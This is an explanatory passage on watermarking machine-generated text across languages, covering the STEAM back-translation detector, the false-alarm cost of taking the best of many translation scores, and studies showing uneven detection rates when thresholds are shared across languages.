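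k-SemStamp's mark vanished. Its clusters and its encoder both come from English, and German sentences presumably land wherever the encoder puts unfamiliar text. A multilingual encoder is the obvious remedy, but the comparison includes no version of k-SemStamp that uses one.

All these thresholds come from unmarked English text. Schäfer and colleagues warn that the real false positive rates for German and French may differ from 1% and 5%, so the high catch rates could be partly due to false positives.

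They also tested only two languages, both with plentiful resources. The method would probably do worse in Tamil, because its encoder processes the last three tokens, which are about three words in English but may be less than one in Tamil. The embedding of a fragment of a letter also carries hardly any meaning, so the embeddings of a word and its Tamil translation would have little in common. The token vocabulary matters even among large models. When Schäfer and colleagues replaced the embeddings of Gemma-7B and Falcon-7B with those of Llama's vocabulary, far more of the watermark survived translation into German, though less survived paraphrasing.

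### Translating the text back

Al Ghanim and colleagues suggest translating a suspect text into English before checking it. Mohamed and Gubri developed the same idea into a method called STEAM, for cases in which the checker doesn't know the original language. It leaves the text generator alone and works with an ordinary green list:

1. Translate the suspect text into three languages picked at random from 133, and compute the green-list z-score of each translation.
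2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the scores of the untried languages from 131 features of their grammar and sounds, on the assumption that similar languages give similar scores.
3. Translate the text into the language that offers the largest expected improvement on the best score so far, and compute its z-score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until 20 languages have had a turn, then keep the highest score.

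Frequent fragments would distort this search, because a language in which unmarked text scores high would always get the top result. Mohamed and Gubri therefore replace γ in the z-score with a baseline for each language, the share of green tokens in 500 human-written texts in that language under the same key. With a baseline of 0.41, the Tamil text in the earlier example would score about 0 instead of 5.3.

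After translation into the 17 languages, STEAM's AUC on Aya-23 text was between 0.967 and 0.982, compared with 0.575 to 0.767 for the plain green list. In Tamil, X-SIR's worst case, STEAM's AUC was 0.967. STEAM's TPR@1% across the languages was lower, from 46.0% in Korean to 66.4% in Persian. This is consistent with the AUCs, because an AUC of 0.97 corresponds to a TPR@1% of about 63% if marked and unmarked scores follow bell curves of the same width.

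### The best of twenty scores

Each extra language gives unmarked text another chance to score high by luck. If 20 tests are independent and each has a 1% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

Each score from unmarked text averages 0, but the highest of 20 averages about 1.9, so a detector that takes the highest score needs a higher threshold. The last column of this table is based on the assumptions that the right language is among those tried and that marked text scores 3.5 on average in that language.

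| Languages tried | False alarms with a threshold of 2.33 | Threshold for 1% false alarms overall | Marked texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.33 | 88% |
| 3 | 3% | 2.71 | 79% |
| 20 | 18% | 3.29 | 58% |
| 133 | 74% | 3.79 | 39% |

The scores of related languages are probably correlated, so the true figure would be somewhat lower than 18%. Mohamed and Gubri report their detection rates at a fixed 1% false positive rate, so if their unmarked texts went through the same search, those rates already account for the extra chances of a false positive. Someone who copies the method but keeps an ordinary threshold risks more false positives than expected. A provider whose chatbot writes mostly in English and two other languages could translate into only those three and keep more of the detection rate.

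Two other results are harder to explain. A green-list watermark depends on exact tokens, so only translation back into the original language should restore it. Twenty random picks from 133 languages would include English 15% of the time, and a bad score for Italian gives little information about where English lies. Yet when Mohamed and Gubri removed English from the candidates, the average AUC on Aya-23 text fell only to 0.967, and the TPR@1% averaged about 45%. Names, numbers and close relatives of English, such as the creole Krio, may preserve some tokens. Otherwise, something other than the recovered mark must separate marked texts from unmarked ones. On Llama-3.2-1B, the same test with Arabic gave an AUC of 0.670 and a TPR@1% of 7.8%.

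Long texts were also harder to detect than short ones, although evidence from a watermark normally accumulates with length. On Aya-23, the TPR@1% averaged 80% for the shortest third of the texts, 54% for the middle third and 33% for the longest. Mohamed and Gubri emphasise only that the AUC stayed high.

### How far back-translation helps

STEAM adds no model when the text is written, so a provider can apply it to text already in circulation and add new languages later. The checker does all the extra work. Twenty translations of one text are free with Google Translate and cost $0.06 with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp or $0.22 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The baselines require 500 human-written texts in each of the 133 languages, and each new key requires scoring all 66,500 texts again.

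The attacker's choice of translator made little difference. Mohamed and Gubri tested all nine attacker-checker pairings of three translation systems on German, Hindi and Hebrew, and the AUC never fell below 0.94. Translating the text twice, for example into French and then Korean, was a stronger attack, with an average AUC of 0.884 and a TPR@1% between 16% and 40%, depending on the languages.

The method is not meant to resist paraphrasing. Even without an attacker, the text is translated twice before the detector scores it, and each translation changes some wording. A user who also asks a chatbot to reword the result would remove more of the green list's evidence, as in the paraphrasing tests in English. Using a semantic watermark with the back-translation might help, but generation would again need the extra models.

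Tigrinya, Xhosa and Yoruba are among the 133 candidates, but the 17 languages in the main test include no African language and none with fewer resources than Tamil or Bengali. Mohamed and Gubri consider a low-quality translator sufficient. This is partly reasonable, since an attacker who relies on a poor translator gets a poor text. But machine translation into a language can be good enough to mislead readers and still too loose to recover the original English tokens.

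### Text written directly in another language

Back-translation is irrelevant when a chatbot writes in Hindi for a Hindi reader. Nemecek and colleagues tested six watermarks, including X-SIR, on text of up to 200 tokens written directly in each of 11 languages. They compared using one detection threshold for all languages, as a company probably would, with using a separate threshold for each. The table gives the average TPR@1% before any editing.

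| Generator | X-SIR, shared threshold | X-SIR, separate thresholds | SynthID-Text, shared threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base model | 78.4% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Gemma, base model | 76.6% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Qwen, base model | 21.5% | 79.4% | 99.7% |
| Mistral, chat version | 26.6% | 30.0% | 90.5% |
| Gemma, chat version | 8.1% | 12.5% | 60.2% |
| Qwen, chat version | 4.3% | 28.6% | 94.1% |

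The scheme designed for many languages was the least reliable of the six in most of these settings, and a scheme with no extra models did far better. Detection was not always most reliable in English. On the Qwen base model, X-SIR's detector caught 82% of the Hindi texts and 17% of the English ones.

Qwen's low rate comes mostly from using one threshold for all languages. Its average AUC was 0.978, so marked and unmarked texts were well separated within each language, but score levels differed between languages. If unmarked Hindi scores higher than unmarked English, the shared threshold has to be raised to avoid flagging the Hindi, and marked English then falls below it. False alarms can also be concentrated in one language, since a 1% rate over 11 equally large sets of text can mean 11% in one language and none in the other ten.

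The tokenizer again causes some of the unevenness in quality. A language that needs more tokens per sentence gets more nudges from the watermark, and in the green-list schemes, including X-SIR, damage to the text tended to increase with the number of nudges. Detection depended more on how consistently the model kept to the language of the prompt. When Nemecek and colleagues repeated part of the test on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the worst-served language did no better, and X-SIR still had the lowest detection rate of the three schemes they tested.

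Setting a separate threshold for each language is the repair that takes the least work, but it requires unmarked text in that language. Nemecek and colleagues set a minimum of 200 unmarked texts for a 1% threshold.
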